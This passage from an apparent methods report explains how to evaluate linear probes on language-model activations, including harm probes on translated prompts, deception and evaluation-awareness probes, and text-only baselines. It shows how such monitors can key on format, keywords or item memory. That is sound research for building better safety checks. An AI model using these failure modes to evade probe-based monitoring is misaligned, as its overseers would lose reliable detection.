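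As with shuffled labels, the score on pseudocategories cannot be used to correct the score on the real task. The classifier with the largest gap on real categories, 7.9 points, had an even larger gap on pseudocategories, 11.0 points. Linear discriminant analysis, the method used in the study that created the dataset, had a smaller gap on pseudocategories (2.1 points) than on real categories (4.5 points).

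Kilgallen and colleagues go further than their results when they write that the advances of later classifiers over the original study appear to vanish without the confound. That is roughly true if we compare the later classifiers' scores on new images with the original method's score on familiar ones. The later classifiers were overrated, but they still did better than the original method when both were tested on new images, scoring 39.8% to 43.3% compared with 35.4%.

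### New people watching familiar videos

In that study, the training and test recordings came from the same person. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, changed the person as well. They examined three published methods for recognising emotions from brain recordings of people watching videos. The designers of the datasets gave each video one emotion label, regardless of what a particular viewer felt. Published evaluations usually test a method on new people who watch the same videos. If the video is the item and the viewer is the condition, this is a transfer test with familiar items.

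Each method uses an encoder to turn a recording into a vector and a classifier to predict the emotion from that vector. During training, the encoders learn to produce similar vectors for different people who watch the same video. This could lead them to represent the video itself, although Xu and Plataniotis did not test whether it does.

They first trained an identity probe, a logistic regression that predicts from the encoder's output which video a person is watching. On people it had not seen, it was right six to fifteen times as often as chance. However, a probe could also beat chance if the encoder represented only the emotion. In a version of one dataset with 12 positive and 12 negative videos, guessing among the 12 videos with the right emotion would give 8.3% accuracy, twice the chance rate of 4.2%. The identity probes reached 27.0% to 58.5% there, so the encoders must represent more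 than the emotion. With nine emotions and only about three videos for each, knowing the emotion would give 33.3%, and the probe on one of the three encoders scored below that, at 25.5%.

The pseudocategory test avoids this difficulty because the emotion cannot help predict the group. Xu and Plataniotis tested the classifiers only on new people, once with familiar videos and once with new ones. Accuracy was higher on familiar videos in every case, by 6.0 to 46.6 points. The encoder that had not exceeded 33.3% had a gap of 21.6 points on the same videos. The classifiers could therefore use features of individual videos that carried over from one viewer to another.

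The third test measured how much of the accuracy for real emotions depends on familiar videos. Each round held out a block of people and a block of videos, and the classifier trained on the other people's recordings for the other videos. Xu and Plataniotis then compared the classifier's accuracy on the held-out people for training videos and for held-out videos. The training set was the same for both scores, as in step 4 of the procedure for probes.

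The results for DAEST, the most accurate of the three methods, on positive and negative videos were as follows:

| Training labels | Familiar videos | New videos | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 81.76% | 61.01% | 20.75 points |
| Permuted | 54.73% | 60.10% | −5.37 points |

The second row corrects for a flaw in the published methods, which stop training at the point with the best test score, so even a useless classifier ends up above 50%. This inflates scores more on the new videos, because that test set is smaller and its scores fluctuate more. To measure the effect, Xu and Plataniotis gave every combination of person and video a random training label. Recognising a video then doesn't help, because its label varies from viewer to viewer. Scores were still 5.37 points higher on the new videos than on the familiar ones. Without that advantage, the drop with real labels would have been larger,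 so the corrected drop is 20.75 − (−5.37) = 26.12 points.

The correction assumes that choosing the best moment adds as much with real labels as with random ones. It may add less when a classifier has something to learn, in which case 26.12 is too high. Choosing the moment on separate people and videos would remove the need for a correction.

For new videos, the comparison between real and permuted training labels is more worrying than the drop itself. DAEST scored only 0.9 points higher with real labels than with permuted ones, and CLISA scored lower with real labels (60.2%) than with permuted ones (61.7%). Neither result is good evidence that the classifier can recognise emotions in new people watching new videos. The third method, MSHCL, did better, scoring 74.0% with real labels and 58.4% with permuted ones, and its corrected drop was only 5.35 points.

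Across all methods and datasets, the corrected drop ranged from 2.17 to 44.43 points. The largest drop was for DAEST on the nine-emotion task. There, every held-out video belonged to an emotion that had lost some of its few training videos, which may explain part of the drop. Xu and Plataniotis nevertheless regard their figures as lower bounds, because they retrained only the classifiers, and the encoders had already been trained on every video, including the held-out ones.

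### What recognising an item does show

Item memory in a new condition is also evidence about what the activations retain. A probe can match the translation T1 to the English original E1 only if something specific to prompt 1 survives translation and remains linearly readable. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, item memory was substantial for light rewritings and close to zero for those that the base model could not read. Both kinds of rewriting preserve prompt length, so length alone cannot explain the difference. The safety classifiers' activations must have retained something else about the lightly rewritten prompts.

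What survives translation may be the harm in the prompt, but it could also be the topic, a name or an unusual word. If the training set labels a burglary request "harmful", a probe that recognises the translated request from the word for "burglar" gives the right answer. It would have answered "benign" if the training label had been "benign", as the pseudocategory results show. An experimenter could find out what survives by changing one feature at a time, such as the names in the translated prompts, and checking whether item memory falls.

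Low item memory does not show that the new condition has destroyed the prompt's content. A linear probe at one layer can miss information that is present elsewhere or in another form. A probe trained on thousands of prompts may also have little item memory even if translation preserves everything about them.

A high score on unseen items is still ambiguous when two properties always go together in training. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a language model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be reading either. With one version of the instructions, two probes were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with the ally. When both were tested on the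 same set of conversations with the rival, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other had 0.080.

Holding out items could not have separated these two probes, because both passed that test perfectly. A harm probe is ambiguous in the same way if the model would refuse every harmful training prompt. To find out whether the probe detects harm or refusal, the experimenter needs harmful test prompts that the model would answer, or harmless ones that it would refuse.

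## What the wording of the prompt predicts on its own

A probe tested on new prompts can't rely on item memory, but it can still use cues that many prompts share. Suppose "steal" and "without getting caught" occur mainly in the harmful half of the running example. A probe can learn this from 160 prompts and apply it to the other 40 without detecting harm itself. Length and layout can also predict the label, as length partly did for Zhang and colleagues' prompts. A text-only baseline measures how well such cues predict the label. They can be enough to predict it almost perfectly, as with the word-count classifier that separated testing from deployment prompts with a score of 0.993.

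### Building a text-only baseline

The usual baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. These are word counts with more weight on rare words. For the English prompts of the running example, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Use the probe's own item split, with 160 training prompts and 40 test prompts in each fold.
2. List every word in the training prompts.
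3. Count how often each of these words occurs in each prompt.
4. Multiply each count by the word's weight. By default, scikit-learn uses ln((1 + N)/(1 + k)) + 1, where N is the number of training prompts and k is the number that contain the word.
5. Rescale each prompt's list of numbers to length 1, so that long prompts don't get larger values.
6. Fit a logistic regression that predicts "harmful" from these numbers.
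7. Process the test prompts with the same word list and weights, ignoring any new words, and compute the AUROC.

If 100 of the 160 training prompts contain "how" and three contain "burglar", their weights are 1.47 and 4.70, so one occurrence of "burglar" counts about three times as much as one of "how". The logistic regression determines whether each word predicts harm.

The features can also be word pairs or short character sequences. "Burglar" and "burglary" are unrelated entries in a word list, but they share most of their character sequences. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses sequences of three to five characters and replaces each count c with 1 + ln c, so a word used twice counts 1.69 times as much as a word used once.

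A probe transferred to another language needs a different comparison, because few of the English words a text classifier was trained on appear in a French translation. The classifier will score close to 0.5 even if the wording gives the label away in both languages. A language model may represent "burglar" and "cambrioleur" with similar activations, which lets the probe use a keyword that the text classifier can't. The experimenter can score the text classifier on the English originals of the test prompts to estimate how well keywords would predict the label if translation preserved all of them.

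### Prompts that share their alarming words

XSTest is a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts designed so that alarming words occur in both classes. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. *Linear Probes Transfer* sorts the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts. Each fold holds out one whole group and uses the other seven to choose the probe's layer.

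The best text classifier used character sequences and had an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier using single words scored 0.679, one using words and word pairs scored 0.680, and one using prompt length scored 0.508. Probes on four base models scored between 0.878 and 0.931 and beat the best text classifier in all eight folds for every model.

In a second test, both kinds of classifier were trained on all of XSTest and scored on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. OR-Bench has different authors from XSTest, and its prompts include 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign and 655 that are toxic.

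| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Character sequences | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On OR-Bench, the probe's lead ranges from 0.03 to 0.20. The last column gives the share of benign prompts to which the probe assigned a probability of harm above 0.5. The same probes flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips.

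When these ordinary instructions replaced the benign OR-Bench prompts, the probes' AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.998. The weights and the toxic prompts were unchanged, so the whole difference comes from the choice of benign prompts. A researcher who tested only on ordinary instructions would have concluded that the probes detect harm almost perfectly, when they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. Some of the apparent errors on OR-Bench may be disputes about labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation procedure.

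The same paper cites a more negative result from Wang and colleagues (2026), whose probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple word-count classifiers performed as well as the probes, and both did poorly on new kinds of data.

### When word counts do better than the probe

The task in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The shortest texts are chat messages, 61 by students and 239 by AI models on the same topics, all cut to 25 words. Cross-validation keeps each student's message in the same fold as the AI messages derived from it.

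Laubrock compares probes on six base models and their post-trained versions with four baselines. Three use only the text: one uses character sequences, another uses words and word pairs, and another uses 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. The fourth is a probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. These vectors can encode similarities in meaning between words, but not word order or context.

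Laubrock reports the scores as d′, the distance between the class means in standard deviations. The last column converts d′ to AUROC using AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), which holds for normally distributed scores.

| Classifier on the chat messages | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Average input embedding | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| Probe, median over models | 1.35 | 0.83 |

Ordinary vocabulary is therefore enough to explain how well the probes identify AI-written messages. The result does not show that the deeper layers lose information about authorship, because the probes read only the last position of the prompt, after a question about the text, whereas the baselines used every word of the message. d′ also varied between 0.95 and 1.80 across individual models.

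The vocabulary cues also depend on the kind of text. The probes had a median d′ of 2.66 on unseen newspaper segments, or an AUROC of about 0.97. Laubrock then applied probes trained on newspaper segments to the chats, and the median d′ for the Gemma 3 models was −0.46, or an AUROC of about 0.37. Kirin's below-chance score came from familiar items with the opposite label, but none of these chats had appeared in training in any form. Features that mark AI-written text in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat. An item split within the newspaper corpus would not have revealed this.

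### A margin over the strongest baseline

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* subtracts the accuracy of the strongest of four baselines from the probe's highest accuracy over all layers, and treats the margin as evidence of information inside the model. The baselines range from TF-IDF to a classifier that is also given the question's domain and expected difficulty.

Subtracting the baseline makes a large difference for some properties. On 784 factual questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Text features alone reached 95.2%, because nearly every such question names a year. For predicting whether the model would answer correctly, the probe's margin over text features was only 2.4 percentage points.

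When the probe predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, its margin was larger on Qwen3-1.7B (7.4 points) and Gemma 2 2B (16.3 points), but only 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen refused only questions about events after its training data. Among questions about such events, the margin was 9.6 points, so the probe was not just detecting recent dates.

Small margins between the probe and the baseline need caution because the probe's score on Qwen is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of four. Having more attempts favours the probe even when there is no signal. The paper dismisses margins of about one point based on a test with shuffled labels. Choosing the layer using only training prompts, as in the XSTest comparison, avoids this advantage.

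"Information inside the model" should also be read narrowly. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so at this stage the prompt and the model's weights determine everything the activations contain about harm. A margin shows that a simple classifier can predict harm better from the activations than from word counts. A more powerful text classifier might close the gap, and one that ran the same language model on the text certainly could.

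Part of a probe's margin over a TF-IDF classifier may come from vocabulary. If "murder" never occurs in the training prompts, the classifier ignores it in the test prompts, but the probe may treat it like "kill" because the model represents the two words similarly. The probe could still be using a keyword, even though it isn't matching exact words. The input-embedding baseline helps check for this because it also has access to similarities between words.

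### Equal accuracy with different cues

A margin of zero doesn't show that the probe and the text classifier use the same cues. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 prompts, so the margin is zero. If both rely on the same words, they will probably fail on mostly the same 20 prompts. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 64 prompts, exactly one will be right on about 32, and neither will be right on about 4.

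Comparing the errors prompt by prompt can reveal the difference. A stronger test is to change the prompts so that the usual words no longer predict the label. Schwarz (2026) did this in *The Entanglement Wall* with pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz checked that the two requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form but asked for different actions. The main test set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs.

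Schwarz first trained difference-of-means probes on five models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The broad test set contained 320 other harmful requests and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest. Two text classifiers used the same training data. None of these classifiers was retrained for Twin-70.

| Classifier | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, Twin-70 |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
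| Words and word pairs | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 |

On the broad test, the probes' margin over the best text classifier is at most 0.012, so they would have earned almost no credit under the strongest-baseline rule. On Twin-70, the margin is between 0.13 and 0.29, so the probes must have used something other than the word cues the text classifiers relied on. Even so, their high score on the broad test greatly overstated how well they separate requests on the same topic.

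The probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. The AUROC can be lower because it also compares requests from different pairs, and the topic can raise or lower both scores in a pair. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner 8, while a harmful request about burglary scores 5 and its partner 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless malware request scores above the harmful burglary request. Three of the four harmful–harmless comparisons are correct, so the AUROC is 0.75.

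Such overlap makes it hard to choose a threshold. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in a separate sample from the broad data. On Twin-70, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, which are legitimate requests about dangerous topics. But they flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words.

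The activations contained more information than these probes used. Schwarz also trained activation classifiers directly on Twin-70, with whole pairs held out, and they reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the three models tested. But a word classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, and adding activation-based predictions to text-based ones did not measurably improve performance. The prompts in each pair share a topic but still differ in wording, probably in the verbs that describe the requested action.

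The word classifier's score of 0.535 in the first experiment showed that cues from the broad data did not work on the matched pairs. It did not show that the wording was well matched, because the pairs may contain cues of their own. To check for these, the experimenter has to train a text classifier on some of the pairs and test it on others.

### Format as a cue

Studies of evaluation awareness often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but many benchmark questions have a fixed format, such as multiple choice, that the probe could use as a cue. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied context and format separately.

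Devbunova took test questions from three benchmarks and user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. An AI model rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice or structured word problems. The opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark, served as evaluations in a casual format. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT requests, which had similar lengths, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The last two columns of the table give the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

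| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual openings | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | deployment | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | deployment | structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the prompt's format in every row. Tone had little effect. When ShareGPT requests were rewritten in academic language without changing their structure, the probe still classified almost all of them as deployment. Some structured rewrites at first included answers supplied by the AI model. Removing these answers made the probe classify more rewrites as evaluation, so the answers had not caused the evaluation classifications.

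Item recognition can't explain the 94.5% either. The rewritten requests came from ShareGPT requests that the probe was trained on with the label "deployment". Recognising them would have pushed the probe towards the correct answer, but the format outweighed any such effect.

Recognition may have contributed to the paired probe's good result. Its training and test sets came from a standard 80/20 split, and Devbunova doesn't mention keeping each request together with its rewrite. If the split ignored the pairing, most rewritten requests in the test set had their original in the training set under the same label. The 7.2% could therefore underestimate the error on new requests.

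The paired probe may also have learned to tell the datasets apart. All deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, and all evaluation prompts came from four benchmarks. When Devbunova applied the probe to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, it classified every one as deployment. This result is not decisive, because a plain harmful request may give no sign that it belongs to a test. Holding out all prompts from one benchmark during training would show whether the probe recognises evaluations in general.

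### Probes that outperform word counts on new data

Text cues do not explain every probe's good performance. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify conversations in which an AI model's response could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o and tested them on six new datasets, which included medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The main probe used activations from Llama-3.3-70B and had a mean AUROC of 0.916. A TF-IDF classifier, the best of several word-count classifiers they tried, did much worse on the new datasets.

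Two features of the design probably widened this gap. McKenzie and colleagues removed training messages whose label a word-count classifier could predict from a few revealing words, such as "minor" or "trivial". This discouraged the probe from learning such shortcuts, but it also removed the best cues for a word-count classifier. The test sets also contained new vocabulary, which such a classifier can't relate to the words in its training data. The comparison is good evidence that the probe generalises beyond its training vocabulary, but the size of its lead partly reflects how hard the task was for a word-count classifier.

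The filtering didn't remove every keyword cue. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did after McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency".

Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to classify the text directly, did better than the probe, so the text contained the necessary information, although extracting it took far more computation. A one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the same task was a weaker classifier than the probe, but combining the two worked better than using either alone, so they must have made partly different errors.

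A probe may outperform text baselines by more when the label concerns the model's own behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* uses probes to predict whether each model will correctly answer factual questions from PopQA. The margin over the strongest text baseline was 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but had a margin of only 5.8 points. When tested on a different dataset without retraining, Llama's probe kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common label, so cues in one dataset's questions are unlikely to explain most of that lead.

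### Combining new items with matched wording

An item split and matched wording rule out different explanations for a high score. To match the wording of a burglary request in the running example, the experimenter adds a benign request with similar words, such as a question about how burglars get past a lock, and keeps both in the same fold.

In the table below, "matched" means that a text-only baseline, trained and tested on separate sets of these prompts, scores close to 0.5. Exact matching is impossible when the label depends on what the prompt asks for, because prompts that ask for different things must differ in their text. A more powerful text classifier may find a difference that word counts miss. The table lists what a high score could mean for a harm probe.

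| Test items | Wording differs between classes | Wording matched between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | The probe may recognise the prompts, use typical words or formats, or detect harm. | Simple word cues are an unlikely explanation, but the probe may still recognise each prompt and recall its label. |
| Unseen | The probe has learned something that holds across prompts. It may be harm, or only the usual words, topics and formats of harmful requests. | The probe separates new requests that simple word counts cannot. It may detect harm or something that accompanies it, such as whether the model would refuse. |

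## How to report a corrected probe score

An AUROC of 0.83 on translations of unseen prompts could be a small or large drop from the probe's AUROC in English. A word-count classifier might also reach 0.83. A reader needs five numbers to interpret a transferred probe's score. The table shows how to obtain them in one fold of the running example, with 160 training prompts and 40 test prompts.

| Number | Classifier and training data | Test data |
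|---|---|---|
| Unseen-item score | probe, 160 English prompts | translations of the other 40 prompts |
| Plaintext baseline | the same probe | English versions of the same 40 |
| Item memory | the same probe | translations of its 160 training prompts, minus the unseen-item score |
| Control floor | the same probe | the same 40 prompts in languages the model cannot read |
| Text-only baseline | word-count classifier, the same 160 English prompts | English versions of the same 40 |

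All five should come from the same items and the same splits. Otherwise, harder test prompts or a larger training set can create a gap that looks like an effect of translation.

### How much of the signal survives

The highest-scoring case in the study by Zhang and colleagues was Llama Guard 3 with prompts in which look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters. Its AUROC on unseen rewritten prompts was 0.845, which is 0.09 below the plaintext baseline of 0.935.

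Expressing the result as a share makes it easier to compare probes with different baselines. The share is the score's distance above chance divided by the baseline's distance above chance:

share retained = (transferred score − 0.5) / (plaintext baseline − 0.5)

For the unseen prompts, this is 0.345/0.435, or about 79%. For the uncorrected score of 0.985, it is 0.485/0.435, or about 111%, as if the rewriting had made harm easier to detect. The scores come from Zhang and colleagues, but the percentages in this example are this report's own calculations.

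The 79% assumes that a probe that detects nothing scores 0.5. For Llama Guard 3, the control floor on unseen items was 0.707, because cues such as length remain in rewritings that the base model cannot read. Measured from 0.5, a score at that floor would count as retaining 48% of the signal. If we measure both scores from the floor instead, the share retained for the look-alike characters falls to about 61%.

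The share also depends on the scale used, because AUROCs bunch together near 1. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROCs of 0.845 and 0.935 correspond to separations between the class means in a ratio of 1.0 to 1.5, or a share of 67%. The share is also unstable when the baseline is close to chance. With a baseline of 0.55, a change of 0.01 in the transferred score moves the share by 20 percentage points. Researchers should therefore report both AUROCs and their difference, and give a share only with its formula.

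Other measures have a different zero point. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses partial correlations, which are 0 when there is no signal, so it divides the correlation on general web text by the correlation on Wikipedia text without subtracting a baseline. Its probes, trained on Wikipedia text, retained 45% to 75% of their signal on the web text.

### When a transferred score exceeds the baseline

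A probe usually loses some accuracy when the condition changes. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which tests probes that estimate a model's uncertainty, finds a clear average gap between scores on the training dataset and on other datasets. A transferred score above the plaintext baseline is therefore suspicious. If the transfer test uses items from the probe's training data and the baseline uses new ones, recognition of the training items is the obvious explanation.

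Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that a transferred probe that beats one fitted within a single condition is carrying item identity, not content. This was a good diagnosis of their 0.985, which fell below the baseline once they held out the items. As a general rule it is too strong, because a transferred score can exceed its reference for several innocent reasons:

- The test items may be easier. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes for unsupported answers did better on question answering from a new dataset than on their original dataset for three of four models. The new dataset contained different questions, so the comparison mixes transfer with difficulty.
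- The reference probe may have had poor training data. *Architecture Determines Observability* also trained probes directly on the web text. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the transferred probe had a partial correlation of 0.190, and the one trained on web text had −0.021. The paper attributes this to a noisier training target in the web text.
- The new condition may make the property easier to read. A translator might replace varied phrasing with uniform phrasing, which leaves less unrelated variation. In the model from the section on recognition, with 160 training prompts and s = 2, halving the item variation in the translations raises the unseen-item score from 0.85 to 0.93.
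- The transferred probe may have had more training items, or the excess may be luck, especially if the researcher reports the best of many layers.

Using the same items in both conditions rules out a difference in difficulty. If the advantage persists on unseen items, recognition can't explain it either. A transferred score below the baseline can still be inflated by recognition. If translation lowers the score by 0.20 and recognition raises it by 0.15, the transferred score is 0.05 below the baseline but still 0.15 too high.

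### Matching the baseline to the transferred score

Part of the drop from the baseline score of 0.935 to the transferred score of 0.845 may come from a smaller training set. The baseline used five-fold cross-validation, so each probe trained on 80% of the items, or 160 prompts. The probes behind the transferred score trained on half the items, or 100 prompts. In the model from the section on recognition, this difference alone lowers the score on unseen items from 0.85 to 0.80 when s is 2.

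The size of this bias in the data is unclear. For a related count of individual prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that halving the training set helped slightly in five of six cases. They also measured the baseline at the layer and position with the best transferred score. A probe at another layer might have done better in plaintext, which would make the loss larger.

The matched version needs no extra training. In each fold of the running example, one probe is trained on 160 English prompts and then scores the other 40 twice, once in English and once in translation. Both scores use the same probe, layer and test prompts, so only the language differs. After five folds, each of the 200 prompts has one score in each language from a probe that wasn't trained on it. The experimenter should compute the AUROC within each fold and then average, because scores from different probes may not share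 a scale.

Some studies instead compare the transferred probe with one trained and tested in the new condition. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports each transferred AUROC as a gain or loss relative to a probe trained on the target dataset. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that predict whether a document answers a search query. Probes trained and tested in the same language generally did better than those transferred from another language.

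As a reference for a harm probe trained on English, one can train a second probe on 160 translations. The retrained probe would show whether a linear probe can separate harmful from benign translations at all, while the plaintext baseline shows how much the English probe's score drops on translations. If the retrained probe scores 0.90 and the English probe 0.65, the translations still contain a usable signal, but the English probe misses much of it. The retrained probe can also use cues that exist only in the translations, so its score should be reported in addition to the plaintext baseline.

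### Counting independent observations

Counting every row as independent exaggerates the evidence, because a probe that misjudges a prompt in English will probably misjudge its translation too. For n items in m versions each, with a correlation of r between versions of the same item, the approximate number of independent observations is

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·r).

The denominator is called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Kish. With 100 items, 10 versions and r = 0.6, the 1,000 rows are equivalent to only 1,000/6.4, or about 156, independent observations. That number would be 1,000 if r were 0 and 100 if r were 1.

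Adding versions of the same items soon stops increasing the effective sample size. With r = 0.6, 20 versions of the 100 items give an effective sample of about 161, and adding more versions can never raise it above 100/0.6, or about 167. Doubling the number of items to 200, with 10 versions each, gives about 313. Even a weak correlation reduces the effective sample substantially when there are many versions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is only about 29% of the number of prompts.

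The formula assumes that items have similar numbers of versions. It applies to averages such as accuracy, so it is only a rough guide for an AUROC. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) write in *Model validation in machine learning* that researchers rarely know r precisely. They recommend treating the number of independent units as the main sample size, which is 200 in the running example, not 400.

The same correlation makes a matched comparison more precise. If a prompt scores unusually high in both languages, most of that excess cancels when the scores are subtracted. For averages with equal variances, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1 − r, so with r = 0.6 it is 40% of what it would be with two separate sets of prompts. Testing the same prompts in both languages therefore helps measure the loss from translation, even though it adds little to the evidence about harm detection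 in general.

### Resampling whole items

A confidence interval can account for this correlation without an estimate of r. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) does this for breast scans by drawing patients at random with replacement and keeping every image of each patient drawn. For the running example, the procedure has five steps:

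1. Save the English and translated scores of every prompt from the fold that held it out.
2. In each fold, draw 20 harmful and 20 benign prompts at random with replacement. Keep both versions of each, and count a prompt twice if it comes up twice.
3. Compute the English AUROC, the translated AUROC and their difference, and average each over the folds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 2,000 times.
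5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each result as its 95% interval.

Resampling rows instead of prompts would treat E1 and T1 as unrelated and, like a row-level test, understate the variance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, avoids resampling rows for this reason. Kirin resamples questions instead of answers and uses the same draws for both sides of a comparison, as in step 3. Laubrock resamples each human-written text together with the AI texts derived from it.

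These intervals can still be too narrow, because step 1 fixes the probes and ignores how much they would change with other training prompts. Retraining the probes on each resample would include that variation, but all copies of a repeated prompt have to stay in the same set. If copies landed in both the training and test sets, the probes could again score well by recognizing items.

Cross-validation also complicates the confidence interval, because each prompt is used for training in some folds and for testing in another. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a sparse logistic regression with 90 observations and 1,000 features, proportions similar to those of a probe. Standard intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times wider. The simulation measured classification error, so the factor may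 differ for an AUROC.

Common corrections for related data underestimate the variance when there are too few groups, and *GYROval* cites a threshold of about 50. The 200 prompts pass this threshold, but a dataset built from 12 templates falls short if each template counts as one group. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several interval methods on simulated questions in related groups, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

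### Why the spread over random splits is not a confidence interval

Repeating a random split 200 times produces 200 scores, but their standard error can understate the uncertainty because all 200 come from the same prompts. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) measured this effect in simulations of brain-imaging studies. With 50 random splits that each left out 20% of the data, the standard formula gave error bars 0.26 times the correct width. According to *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020), popular tests based on repeated splits are not guaranteed to be correct, for the same reason.

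One case from Zhang and colleagues shows how misleading the standard error could be. Its held-out AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across splits. If that range covers the middle 95% of the scores, their standard deviation is about 0.04. With 200 splits, the standard error is 0.04/√200, or about 0.003. Using 20,000 splits would reduce it to about 0.0003 without any new prompts.

The range of scores reflects only these 200 prompts, so it is not a confidence interval. Its width also depends on the chosen test size, since 40 test prompts give noisier scores than 100. The range is worth reporting, labeled as a range, next to an interval from resampling items.

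### Choosing the layer and penalty

The experimenter must choose a probe's settings, mainly the layer and the strength of regularisation, which is a penalty on the weights. Nested selection repeats this choice within each training set, so the test prompts don't influence it.

In one fold of the running example, the experimenter divides the 160 training prompts into five inner groups of 32, keeping both versions of a prompt in the same group. For each combination of layer and penalty, a probe trains on four groups and predicts the fifth, until each group has been predicted once. The experimenter picks the combination with the best average score, refits the probe on all 160 prompts and scores it once on the 40 test prompts. With 28 layers and five penalties, there are 140 combinations, so the five outer folds need 5 × (5 × 140 + 1) = 3,505 fits. This is practical for linear probes because the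 model has to compute the activations only once.

The experimenter also has to decide which language's scores to use when choosing a layer. English scores suit a probe that will be used on languages without labelled data. Scores on translated prompts may identify a layer that transfers better, but the translations must be of prompts that the inner probe was not trained on. Otherwise the choice favours layers that make items easy to recognise.

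Bernardelle and colleagues show how much choosing a layer on the test data can raise a probe's score. For their main score, they chose the layer and one of 13 penalties using validation queries. In separate rows labelled "oracle", they reported the score of the layer that did best on the test queries, and stated that this was not a valid way to choose. Across six models and three versions of the task, the oracle score was 0 to 0.037 higher than the main score, on agreement scales where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1.

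The advantage gained by selecting on test data grows with the number of alternatives. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, with random labels and a very large number of noise features, selecting the best features on all the data before cross-validation gives 93.3% accuracy, while selecting them inside each training set gives 51.7%. The rule of using only training data also applies to anything else learned from the data, such as the scaling of activations and the threshold for flagging a prompt, and to informal decisions, such as changing the prompt format after looking at the test scores.

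### When to report "unmeasured"

A score that does not clearly exceed the control floor shows neither that the probe detects harm in that condition nor that the model has lost the information. Zhang and colleagues call such a condition "unmeasured". Their software returns no value for prompts in that condition, rather than "not decoded", so that later counts do not include failed measurements as findings about the model.

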